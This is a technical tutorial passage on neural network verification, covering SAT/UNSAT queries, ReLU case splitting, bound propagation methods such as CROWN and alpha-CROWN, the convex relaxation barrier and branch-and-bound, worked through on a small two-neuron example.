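# Pruning the search in neural network verification: constraint propagation, case splitting and SAT techniques

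## The question a verifier answers

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in some range. Ordinary testing runs the network only on chosen inputs, while a program called a verifier analyzes the whole range at once. If it succeeds, the verifier produces either a proof that the network never gives a certain unwanted output in that range or a particular input for which it does. Developers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition, which included networks that advise aircraft, predict power flows, detect malware and classify images.

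A verifier cannot check inputs one at a time, because a range of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. The most common kind of network divides that range into finitely many pieces and is linear on each, but the number of pieces can double with each added neuron. Verifiers therefore depend on pruning, which means ruling out large groups of cases with one short argument.

### Queries and counterexamples

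A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and an unwanted condition on the output. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) write the network as a function f, the input region as X and the set of unwanted outputs as Y. The question is whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. Such an x is a counterexample. If one exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable); otherwise it is UNSAT. X and Y are usually defined by linear constraints, such as "the first input lies between 0 and 1" or "the second output is at least as large as the first".

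The query describes a failure, so UNSAT means that no input causes the failure and the property holds. Newcomers often get this backwards.

A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID* that the satisfying assignment is itself the proof. However, computers round their arithmetic, so a counterexample near the edge of Y may fall on either side of it depending on the software. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, which could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, and two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues ran every submitted input through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and required it to meet the original specification exactly. An output that missed by at most 0.0001 still earned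 its points, but it could not overturn another tool's UNSAT answer. An UNSAT answer provides no single input to test, and most of the difficulty of verification comes from UNSAT answers.

### Two phases per neuron, 2^n cases

Each neuron in a network computes a pre-activation, z, which is a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant. It then applies an activation function to z to produce its output. The most widely studied activation function in verification is the ReLU, max(0, z), which has two linear pieces. A ReLU is in its active phase when z ≥ 0, where it outputs z, and in its inactive phase when z ≤ 0, where it outputs 0. Both phases give the same output at z = 0, so that point can be assigned to either.

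Everything in such a network except the ReLUs is already linear. Fixing the phase of every neuron in the first layer turns each ReLU there into a linear equation (output equals z, or output equals 0) and an inequality that defines where the equation applies. The second layer's pre-activations are then linear functions of the input, and fixing the phases there does the same for the third layer. Once every phase is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can decide whether they have a solution.

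So one could answer any query by trying every combination of phases and giving each to a linear solver. Neurons that stay in one phase throughout the region need only that phase considered. A neuron is called unstable if the known limits on z do not settle its phase. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n possible combinations, and there can be fewer because some contradict themselves. For example, if one neuron has pre-activation z and another has z + 1, no input makes the first strictly active and the second inactive.

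*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the first dedicated verifiers for ReLU networks, reported that solvers left to enumerate the cases do run into this worst case, making the approach practical only for very small networks. With 300 unstable neurons, there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every query. Most current verifiers use branch-and-bound, a loop that splits off cases only where an argument that takes less computation has failed.

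### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, with pre-activations

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

and one output, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. As a query, the region is the square of all allowed inputs and the unwanted condition is y > 2.5.

Both neurons are unstable because z1 is 2 at the corner (1, 1) and −2 at the opposite corner, and z2 takes the same two values at the other two corners. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles, one for each combination of phases.

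| z1 | z2 | Triangle | y in that triangle | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2·x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | top | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | left | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2 because x1 cannot exceed 1. The middle rows each keep one neuron's sum, which also cannot exceed 2 because x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. The maximum of y is therefore 2. No input gives y > 2.5, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds with a margin of 0.5. If the unwanted condition were y > 1.5, the answer would be SAT. One counterexample would be (1, 0), where both pre-activations equal 1 and y = 2.

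### Sound, complete, and why sampling is neither

A verifier is sound if it never answers UNSAT when a counterexample exists. A program that always answered "unknown" would therefore be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers SAT or UNSAT correctly. Going through the four triangles above is a complete method, and so is going through 2^300 cases, although the second could not finish in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes an entry from the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List. They call the tool complete for ReLU networks because it will always reach a true or false result given enough time. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition, searches for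 a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with computed limits on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither attempt works.

Sampling inputs is an obvious alternative that takes little computation. A single sampled input that gives the unwanted output disproves the property, but finding none in a million samples doesn't prove it, because the rest of the region remains unexamined. If the small network's property is changed to "y never exceeds 1.99", it is false, but the inputs that violate it form a thin strip along the right edge of the square, covering about 0.25 per cent of its area. A hundred inputs drawn uniformly at random miss the strip about 78 per cent of the time.

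Directed searches do better than random draws. A common one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closest to failure, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. It can still miss counterexamples, and SoundnessBench, a set of test queries that Kaulen and colleagues describe, includes some deliberately built to be hard for it to find. Every query in the 2025 edition is SAT, so a tool that answers UNSAT on any of them very likely has a bug.

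SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, spreads sample points evenly over the region and refines the promising ones by optimisation. It reports UNSAT when the range of outputs it has found does not overlap the unwanted set. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range of outputs may be wider than the range found from samples. Ladner and colleagues list only two incorrect results or missing counterexamples for it. This is a good record but a weak test of its UNSAT answers, because the true answer to most queries is unknown and a false UNSAT is detected only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

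### Clauses and unit propagation

Each ReLU is in one of two phases, so part of a verification query resembles a problem in true-or-false variables. For that part, verifiers can borrow from the older field of Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. The two answers to a verification query, SAT and UNSAT, take their names from this problem.

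SAT solvers, the programs for this problem, normally take a formula as a list of clauses. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause states that at least one of its literals is true. An assignment has to satisfy every clause. Here is a formula with three variables (∨ means "or", ¬ means "not"):

(a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c)

If a is true, the first clause is satisfied. The second clause then requires c to be true, because ¬a is false. The third requires b to be false, because ¬c is false. If a is false, the first clause requires b to be true, and the third then requires c to be false. Each value of a therefore determines b and c, so only two of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula.

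Each step uses unit propagation. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true. The rule involves no guessing, and each literal it forces may leave another clause with only one literal that can still be true.

To use this on a network, Elsaleh and colleagues give every ReLU a Boolean variable that is true when the neuron is active and false when it is inactive. In the small network, these variables are r1 and r2. When both neurons are inactive, y is 0, so any input with y > 2.5 would need at least one active neuron, which gives the clause (r1 ∨ r2). If a verifier is looking at the inputs where the first neuron is inactive, it can derive by unit propagation that the second must be active, with no arithmetic on x1 or x2. But clauses over phases cannot express every fact about the network. For example, (r1 ∨ r2) does not imply that y is at most 2, and proving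 that requires the linear constraints.

### Aircraft advisories and altered pixels

Two kinds of query are common in verification work. The older comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn away from an intruder. Its designers first computed the advice as a large table of scores. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for the avionics of the time, and a neural network trained to approximate it performed as well in simulation. Katz and colleagues report that the table takes over 2 GB and the networks that can replace it take under 3 MB.

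There are 45 of these networks. The full problem has seven inputs, but the designers divided two of them (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory) into steps and trained one network for each combination. The five remaining inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes these networks as the most used reference implementation in the literature.

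Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" under certain conditions with the intruder directly ahead. Earlier certification work had already simulated 1.5 million encounters, but as they point out, no number of encounters rules out a fault somewhere in a continuous input space. A counterexample still needs interpreting. Their second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result. The failures later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

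The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Each query has a time limit of 116 seconds. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) caution that most work on these networks treats each advisory in isolation, whereas avoiding a collision depends on how the aircraft move as one advisory follows another.

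Image robustness queries have many more inputs and much smaller regions. Each query starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and lets every pixel value change by at most a small amount ε. The unwanted condition is that some other class scores at least as high as the right one. With ten classes, this condition consists of nine alternatives joined by "or". Typical values of ε are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 inputs. At the upper end, Ladner and colleagues list queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, in which between one pixel and all of them may change.

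An UNSAT answer here applies only to the neighbourhood of one image. To judge a whole classifier, researchers therefore run one query per test image and count how many images the verifier certifies. In the 2026 competition report, one CIFAR-10 network classified 83.54 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. With ε at 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 66.04 per cent as correct and robust, and had reached no answer on 6.58 per cent after 1,000 seconds.

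## Bound propagation: computing limits on every neuron

Bound propagation starts from the limits on a network's inputs and derives guaranteed lower and upper limits on every neuron, layer by layer. If the upper limit on the output is below the value that counts as a failure, the query is UNSAT and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, the limits on the hidden neurons still fix the phases of some ReLUs, so the verifier never has to split on them.

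Bound propagation is sound because the true values always lie inside the limits. Its variants differ in how tight the limits are and how long they take to compute.

### Intervals

The simplest variant records a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute these intervals from their midpoints and half-widths. Suppose the values entering a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and constants b. The pre-activations then have

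midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The lower limit is the midpoint minus the half-width, and the upper limit is the midpoint plus the half-width. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so an interval [l, u] before the ReLU becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)] after it. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the small network, both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1. The weights of z1 are 1 and 1, and those of z2 are 1 and −1, so both pre-activations have midpoint 0 and half-width 2. The two ReLU outputs, h1 and h2, each lie between 0 and 2, so y = h1 + h2 lies between 0 and 4.

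The true maximum of y is 2. The intervals for z1 and z2 are exact, so the whole error comes from the final sum. z1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). No input can be at both corners, so y never reaches the sum of the two upper limits. Interval propagation misses this because the intervals do not record that z1 and z2 depend on the same x1 and x2.

Comparisons between two scores have the same problem. Suppose a classifier's scores for two classes are s and s − 1, with s between 0 and 10. The first score is always higher by 1, but the separate intervals, [0, 10] and [−1, 9], allow the second to be higher by 9. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one set of last-layer weights from the other and bounding the difference directly. This removes only the error introduced by the last layer. They say interval bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks,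 although a network can adapt during training until its own interval bounds are tight.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A tighter method has to keep the connection between a neuron's output h and its pre-activation z. For a stable neuron, which stays in one phase throughout the region, the connection is already linear. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a bend at z = 0 that no single linear equation can describe. Verifiers replace the bend with three inequalities:

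h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ruediger Ehlers.

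The triangle also contains points that no ReLU produces. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to −ul/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, as in the small network, the upper line is z/2 + 1, so the excess at z = 0 is 1. The triangle's area is −ul/2, so tighter limits on z shrink it, and it reduces to the exact ReLU graph when either limit reaches 0.

### Substituting linear bounds backwards

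Linear bound propagation uses the sides of these triangles without calling a solver. It starts with the formula for the output and works back towards the inputs, replacing each ReLU output with a line in z and each z with its formula in terms of the layer before. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a version called CROWN. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, works in much the same way. In the small network the steps are:

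y = h1 + h2
≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1)
= (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2
= x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals because the intervals no longer contain x2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still does not prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

In larger networks some neurons have negative coefficients. For an upper bound on the output, a neuron with a positive coefficient takes its upper line and a neuron with a negative coefficient takes its lower line, because subtracting a smaller quantity leaves a larger result. A lower bound needs the opposite choice. After the last substitution only a linear expression A·x + c remains. Its maximum over a box with centre x0 and half-width ε is

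A·x0 + c + ε(|A1| + |A2| + …),

so finding it takes no search. For x1 + 2 on the square, this is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

The substitution can't use a triangle until it has values for l and u, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on every hidden neuron, starting with the earliest layer and treating each neuron as if it were the output. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as on the order of m²n³, compared with exponential time for exact methods. Their implementation produced a guarantee for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

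### How limits remove cases

A neuron with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 is stable, and each neuron found to be stable this way halves the number of phase combinations. A stable neuron also adds no relaxation error, because its linear equation is exact.

In the part of the square where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, both pre-activations lie between 0.1 and 1.4. Both neurons are therefore active, and backward substitution gives y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. No case split is necessary. Interval arithmetic would still fail here, because it adds the two upper bounds of 1.4 and gives 2.8.

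A bound on the output can remove many more cases at once, and it can do so while neurons are still unstable. Consider the inputs with x1 ≤ 0.5, which make up three quarters of the square. Both pre-activations now run from −2 to 1.5, so the upper line of each ReLU is (3/7)(z + 2). Substituting gives

y ≤ (3/7)(2·x1 + 4) ≤ 15/7 ≈ 2.14.

The limit is below 2.5, so the verifier can discard this region without separately examining any of the four phase combinations that occur in it. α,β-CROWN can run this kind of test on tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor (GPU), according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

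An upper limit above 2.5 neither proves nor disproves the property. On the full square the limit was 3, even though no counterexample exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) therefore classifies intervals and CROWN as sound but incomplete.

### Choosing the lower line

The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but backward substitution can use only one lower line. Any line h ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

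Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this rule on image classifiers. On two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN could guarantee a correct answer for image changes 19 to 26 per cent larger on average than Fast-Lin could, but it took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

The smallest area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the verifier needs a lower limit on y in the small network. Substitution gives

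y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2,

and the minimum of this expression over the square is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. Since u and |l| are both 2, CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1 and concludes that y ≥ −2. With both slopes at 0, the result is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The area is the same for either choice, so the rule has no basis for preferring the better one.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced as a step in branch-and-bound, adjusts the slopes to suit the bound in question. It computes the bound and its gradient, which is the rate at which the bound would change with each slope. It then moves all the slopes a little in the direction that improves the bound, resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. In the example, lowering both slopes from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on y from −2 to −1, and lowering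 them to 0 raises it to 0. Every setting along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no such steps and every slope fixed at 0 or 1, and puts the price of T steps at T full backward passes.

Better slopes for the lower lines cannot improve the upper limit of 3 in the small network, because both coefficients in y = h1 + h2 are positive and the calculation uses only upper lines. In a deeper network, lower lines in early layers affect l and u in later layers, which determine those layers' upper lines. A better slope in the first layer can therefore tighten the upper bound at the output.

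### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear programming solver can instead take all the triangles and find the largest y that satisfies every inequality. A linear program (LP) can use both lower sides of each triangle, so its bound is at least as tight as the one from backward substitution with the same l and u. In the small network, both methods give 3. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1 and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, so the LP allows y = 3, although the true value there is 2.

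Salman and colleagues studied how much verifiers could gain by solving the relaxed problem better. They showed that most fast verifiers of the time, including CROWN, DeepPoly and interval methods, belong to one family, which relaxes each activation function separately. For ReLU networks, the best result this family can reach is that of the LP with all the triangles, using the tightest l and u that earlier LPs can provide. The same limit applies to the verifiers that worked on the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which any trial solution gives a valid bound.

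Measuring this limit required solving LPs for every neuron in the network, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each network, the team measured the share of test images that an exact solver or an attack could show to be vulnerable, and the share that each verifier failed to certify. The true share of vulnerable images lies between the two. The rows below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

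| Training | ε | Shown vulnerable | Not certified: exact solver | Not certified: best LP | Not certified: fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| With the linear bounds as part of the objective | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the first network, solving the LPs exactly certified about 10 percentage points more than the fast bounds did, and the exact solver certified another 27 points, even with a one-hour time limit. So most of the fast bounds' shortfall came from the triangles. The last row shows that the barrier matters much less for a network whose training took the bounds into account.

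In a separate experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε that each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.5 to 2. This evidence is weaker, because the team could test only ten images from each dataset and the attack may have missed smaller changes that would also have fooled the network.

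They called this the convex relaxation barrier and suggested several causes. Relaxing each ReLU on its own interval loses the correlations between neurons in a layer. Loose limits in early layers make the later ones looser, and every unstable neuron adds error.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but considers the weighted sum and the ReLU together, so its inequalities can refer to the neuron's individual inputs. For the small network, one such inequality is

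h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

If the neuron is active, h1 = x1 + x2, which is at most 1 + x2 because x1 ≤ 1. If it is inactive, h1 = 0, which is also at most 1 + x2 because 1 + x2 is never negative. So h1 ≤ 1 + x2 in both cases, and by the same argument h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum and proves the property. The paper reports that a fast algorithm based on this relaxation outperformed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier.

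Multi-neuron relaxations instead use inequalities that involve the outputs of several neurons at once. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, point out that computing the tightest convex region for a whole layer takes exponential time. PRIMA therefore forms many small overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons, and handles each group as follows:

1. It encloses the possible pre-activations of the group in a simple shape with 3^k − 1 inequalities, where k is the size of the group. This gives 26 inequalities for three neurons and 242 for five.
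2. It cuts this shape where each pre-activation is 0. Within each piece every ReLU is linear.
3. It computes a convex region that contains the results from all the pieces, using an approximation that takes polynomial time.
4. It adds the inequalities that describe the region to an LP for the whole network.

With the small network's two neurons in one group, the simple shape is a diamond, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 both lie between −2 and 2. The cuts divide the diamond into the four phase combinations. In all four, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so the tightest convex region satisfies h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which again proves the property. A multi-neuron relaxation thus does a small case analysis once and keeps the result as linear inequalities, so the LP never has to branch on those cases.

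With PRIMA, Müller and colleagues verified up to 14 per cent more images than earlier work on ReLU networks. On networks with smooth activation functions, they verified up to 30 per cent more for sigmoid and up to 34 per cent more for tanh. They also verified properties of a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. PRIMA is still incomplete, and they describe it as competitive on ReLU networks with the GPU-based branch-and-bound verifiers of the time, so it did not make splitting obsolete.

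Splitting also overcomes the barrier with only the ordinary triangles. The region with x1 ≤ 0.5 already has an upper limit of 2.14. In the rest of the square, both pre-activations run from −0.5 to 2, so the upper line is 0.8(z + 0.5), and substitution gives y ≤ 0.8(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4. Both limits are below 2.5, so a single split at x1 = 0.5 proves the property.

### Cost against tightness

The table compares the methods on the small network, without any splitting.

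| Method | What it records | Main cost | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each neuron | About two runs of the network | 4 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | An upper and a lower line for each unstable neuron | A backward substitution for every neuron | 3 |
| α-CROWN | The same, with adjustable lower slopes | Repeated backward substitutions | 3 |
| LP with triangles | Three inequalities for each unstable neuron | One LP for each limit | 3 |
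| Multi-neuron relaxation | Inequalities linking several neurons | Inequalities for many groups, then an LP | 2 |

α-CROWN and the LP are closer than the table might suggest. With the same l and u, the best slopes can match the LP's answer. α-CROWN can also improve l and u while it improves the output bound, whereas an LP has to keep them fixed, because making them variables would destroy its linearity. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the LP began well ahead, and α-CROWN overtook it as the intermediate limits improved. A new LP with the improved limits was then slightly tighter again. They estimate that α-CROWN is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which extends the method to case splits, likewise reports that LPs took much longer on CIFAR-10 networks.

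Inside branch-and-bound, a faster bounding method can be the better choice even if it leaves more cases open. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with BaBSR, which uses LPs and the same basic rule for choosing splits. On the easiest of their CIFAR-10 queries, BaBSR averaged 585 branches and 522.5 seconds, or about 0.9 seconds per branch. The α-CROWN version averaged 2,589 branches but only 11.9 seconds, or about 0.005 seconds per branch. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since α-CROWN can process many branches together on a GPU and the LP solver cannot.

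Recomputing even linear bounds for every subproblem is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a full recalculation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Keeping the old linear expressions and evaluating them on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. Existing implementations usually compute the limits on hidden neurons once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bound. The triangles in a small subproblem can then be almost as large as in the original region, so later methods use the property and the case decisions to shrink them.

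### No fixed relaxation is exact for every network

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations cannot eliminate the need for splitting, however large the group of neurons.

The triangle relaxation has a known weakness. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and its maximum is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. Rewriting the network does not help because, as Mao and colleagues recount, Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that the triangle is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function. A stronger relaxation is enough for this function, since an inequality that also involves x2 closes the gap in the network above.

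For other networks it isn't, even if the relaxation treats all the neurons in each layer together. In one example, the first part of a network turns a square of inputs into pairs of non-negative numbers (u1, u2). The possible pairs include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The relaxation replaces the set of possible pairs with a convex region, which must include the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every possible pair. The relaxation therefore gives a lower limit of 0 or less, although the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output weights by a large number can make this error arbitrarily large.

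Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues show this by adding layers that only copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, the two parts of the network are too far apart for any one group of layers to cover both. The argument holds when each group contains any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, and they extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks. Only a relaxation that covers the entire network is always exact, and computing it is no easier than the original problem. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and have formalised the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

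The theorem shows that every fixed relaxation fails on some network. Such networks may be rare in practice, and no one has measured multi-neuron relaxations the way Salman and colleagues measured the triangle relaxation. But the theorem does rule out a complete verifier that relies on a fixed relaxation alone.

Mao and colleagues also show that splitting restores completeness. If a verifier divides the input region into pieces whose images remain convex after every layer, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on each piece. In the worst case, this relaxation needs no more pieces than one that treats neurons separately, and in one constructed example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. However, it takes a lot of computation on large networks, so using fewer pieces may not reduce the total running time.

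## Case splitting: dividing the problem when bounds are too loose

When the bounds on the output are too loose to settle a query, a verifier divides the query into subproblems and computes new bounds for each. Each subproblem is the original query plus extra constraints, such as "the first neuron is active" or "x1 is at least 0". These constraints shrink the relaxation, which usually tightens the bounds. If the new bounds refute a subproblem, the verifier discards it along with every case inside it. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem again.

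### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch-and-bound goes back to work by Land and Doig in 1960. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several verifiers with different origins, including Reluplex, were special cases of branch-and-bound.

They first turn the query into a minimisation problem by adding layers to the end of the network so that its only output is a margin, which is negative at every counterexample. In the small network the margin is 2.5 − y. If the verifier can show that the margin never falls below 0, the answer is UNSAT.

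The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover all of it.
3. Run the network on at least one input from each part. If the margin is negative there, stop and answer SAT.
4. Compute a lower limit on the margin over each part. Discard the part if the limit is 0 or more, and otherwise add it to the list.
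5. If the list is empty, stop and answer UNSAT.

In practice, the verifier also runs steps 3 and 4 on the whole query before the first split, in case no split is necessary.

The loop does not specify which subproblem to take, how to split it or how to compute the bounds, and verifiers differ mainly in these choices. Planet, the verifier in which Ruediger Ehlers introduced the triangle relaxation, works through the open subproblems and has no rule for preferring one neuron over another.

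The input for step 3 can come from the calculation in step 4. Suppose the unwanted condition for the small network is y > 1.5. Backward substitution gives the upper bound x1 + 2 on y, which is largest where x1 = 1. Everywhere on that edge, y equals 2, so any input the verifier tries there is a counterexample, and the verifier can stop without splitting.

### Splitting on phases

The original condition, y > 2.5, does require a split, because the upper limit on y over the whole square is 3. One way to split is to fix the phase of an unstable neuron. This replaces the neuron's triangle with a single line and adds a constraint on the sign of its pre-activation.

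If the first neuron is inactive, h1 = 0 and only the second neuron contributes:

y ≤ z2/2 + 1 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

This case closes at once, although the phase of the second neuron is still open. If the first neuron is active, h1 = z1 and

y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The limit is still 3, reached at the corner (1, 1). The new constraint z1 ≥ 0 does not exclude that corner, because z1 = 2 there. The verifier has to split this case again, on the second neuron.

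| Subproblem | Upper limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 inactive | 2 | Discard |
| z1 active | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 active, z2 inactive | 2 | Discard |
| z1 active, z2 active | 2 | Discard |

The verifier discards three cases, whereas full enumeration would check four. It computes five bounds to do so, so branch-and-bound saves no work on a network this small. It saves work on larger networks because discarding one subproblem can eliminate many phase combinations at once. With 300 unstable neurons, a subproblem discarded after ten splits can contain up to 2^290 of them.

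### Cutting the input region

The other way to split is to cut the input region in two. Every neuron stays in the relaxation, but the inputs vary less, so l and u move closer together and the triangles shrink.

Cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives a left and a right half. On the left, both pre-activations run from −2 to 1, so the upper line of each ReLU is (z + 2)/3 and

y ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.

The left half closes. On the right, both pre-activations run from −1 to 2, the upper line is (2/3)(z + 1), and

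y ≤ (2/3)(2·x1 + 2) ≤ 8/3 ≈ 2.67.

This is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the right half at x1 = 0.5. The limits on the two new pieces are 1.8 and 2.4, both below 2.5, which completes the proof with three regions.

Cutting at x2 = 0 first works less well. In the half with x2 ≥ 0, z1 runs from −1 to 2 and z2 from −2 to 1, and the limit is

y ≤ x1 + x2/3 + 4/3 ≤ 8/3.

The other half mirrors it and has the same limit, so neither closes. If the verifier then cuts both halves at x1 = 0, it ends with four regions, two of which have a limit of exactly 2.5 and only just close. This was predictable from the first calculation on the whole square, since its result, x1 + 2, does not contain x2.

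A cut's position matters as well as its direction. Most verifiers that cut inputs do so at the midpoint, but the cut at x1 = 0.5 in the previous section needed only two regions.

### When input cuts work and when phase splits do

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a few cuts in each direction make the region much smaller. In their 2017 comparison, Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSB, which splits on inputs, on 188 ACAS Xu queries. It solved 98.40 per cent within one hour each. Reluplex, which splits on phases, solved 79.26 per cent within two hours. However, the two programs used different linear programming solvers, and BaBSB's may have been faster.

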